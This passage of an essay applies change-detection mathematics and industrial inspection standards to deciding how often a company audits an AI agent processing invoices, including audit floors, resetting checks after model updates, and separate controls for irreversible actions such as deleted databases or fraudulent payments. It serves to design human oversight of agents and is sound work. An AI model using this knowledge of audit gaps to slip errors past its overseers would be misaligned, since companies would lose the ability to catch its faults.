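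Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that for any fixed limit on the share of observations, their method does as well as full observation in the limit where false alarms become extremely rare. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) reports that a related method stayed within 10% of the shortest delay for measurements following a bell curve, while cutting observations by more than half. An auditor learns less from an invoice audit than from such a measurement, because nearly all audits come out the same way. Both results also depend on the observer knowing what the data look like before and after the change, which a company seldom does. If auditors can't recognise the new errors, the score won't rise at all.

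The related method also treats skipped checks in the opposite way from the trust loop. It tracks the probability that a change has already happened, which rises with every observation the observer skips. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deteriorating at any given invoice, and the company currently puts the probability that it already has at 2%. After 1,000 unchecked invoices, that probability is 11%. An analyst who counted those invoices as correct would instead have become more confident in the agent.

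### Rules for AI agents

Four rules for auditing AI agents follow from this work. Their support comes mostly from mathematics and from long use in factories and at borders, so applying them to AI agents often relies on analogy.

**The audit rate should stay above zero.** Every plan described here has a floor, such as Dodge's fraction f or two batches in five. One argument for a floor is that in the mathematics of the runaway loop, checking that fell to zero stayed there. Banerjee and Veeravalli's worst-case analysis also requires the cap on skipped observations. Neither argument gives a universal percentage, so the company has to calculate its rate from the delay it can accept. To notice a tripling of errors within two months, for example, it needs about 440 audits a month by auditors who catch 80% of faults.

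**A company should count audited tasks, not time, when deciding whether to lower the audit rate.** Eight weeks with no faults found might include a thousand audits or none. Dodge's clearing number counts inspected items, and so does *MIL-STD-1916*, a later US military standard, when goods arrive in a continuous stream. Under that standard, inspectors may move to the reduced level only after a set number of inspected units without a defect, and they must move back after one defective unit. The company should also multiply its count by the share of faults its auditors catch, as with a clean month.

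**Heavy checking should resume after a new model, tool or type of task.** Manufacturing standards support this by analogy. The Department of Defense has inspectors return to the normal level when production becomes irregular, and ISO applies its scheme separately to each producer and each production process. A new model is arguably a new process. There is also some direct evidence from AI. Li found that using audits of an old coding agent to correct the grades of its successor made the error in the comparison about five times as large. How long the heavy checking should last is a matter of judgement. A hundred sound invoices in a row is a weak test, since an agent that gets 3% wrong has a 30% chance of passing at the first attempt if auditors catch 40% of faults. A developer may also update a model without telling its customers, and then only the regular audits can reveal the change.

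**Irreversible actions need separate audit rules.** The Department of Defense applies its switching rules to each class of defect independently, so a long run without minor defects doesn't reduce the inspection for critical ones. It also warns that its plans don't suit products with only a few defects per million, and ruinous payments should be at least that rare. For an AI agent, the main reason for separate rules is that a company can correct a wrong tax code after an audit finds it, but may not be able to undo a deleted database or a payment to a fraudster. A good record on small invoices therefore shouldn't reduce the auditing of large ones. Requiring a person's approval may not be enough protection, since the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Software-enforced payment limits, or a waiting period before large transfers, don't depend on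 anyone's attention.

The last two rules can conflict with the aim of saving money. Under Dodge's plan, returning to full checking means checking 173 invoices on average at an error rate of 1%. That is less than 2% of a month's work, so the company can easily do it after every update. But if it kept a separate count for each of 50 types of task, an update that reset them all would require about 8,700 checks, most of a month's invoices. To avoid this, it would have to group tasks that are likely to fail in the same way, and the inspection standards include no method for identifying such tasks.

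### The case for a lower floor

A floor costs money every month, including the many months in which the agent is fine. How high it should be depends on how often agents deteriorate and what that costs. Suppose a thorough audit costs $20, an error costs $500, and the agent's error rate triples once a year. While this goes unnoticed, the 200 additional errors cost $100,000 a month. With A audits a month, the company spends $20 × A on audits and needs 880 / A months to notice the problem. The total is lowest when

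A = √(880 × 100,000 / (20 × 12)) ≈ 600

where 12 is the number of months between deteriorations. That is 6% of invoices. At this level the audits cost about $12,000 a month, and the company still loses about the same amount, on average, to errors it hasn't noticed yet.

Because of the square root, the best number of audits changes more slowly than the risk. If the agent deteriorated once in four years instead of once a year, the company would need half as many audits. If it handled ten times as many invoices, the company would need only about three times as many audits, so the share of invoices audited could fall from 6% to 2%. A large company may therefore waste effort by auditing the same percentage as a small one.

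A company can also set a lower floor if the agent's serious errors are visible within days, or if it concentrates its checks after a fault, as Banerjee and Veeravalli propose. Fewer audits may leave auditors time to do each one properly.

A floor of zero can be right for some work. If an error cost $1 instead of $500, a tripled error rate would cost the company $200 a month. That would pay for ten audits a month, which would take more than seven years to detect the change. The company would do better to skip the audits and accept the errors, provided it doesn't later cite the resulting clean record as a reason to trust the agent with work where errors cost more.
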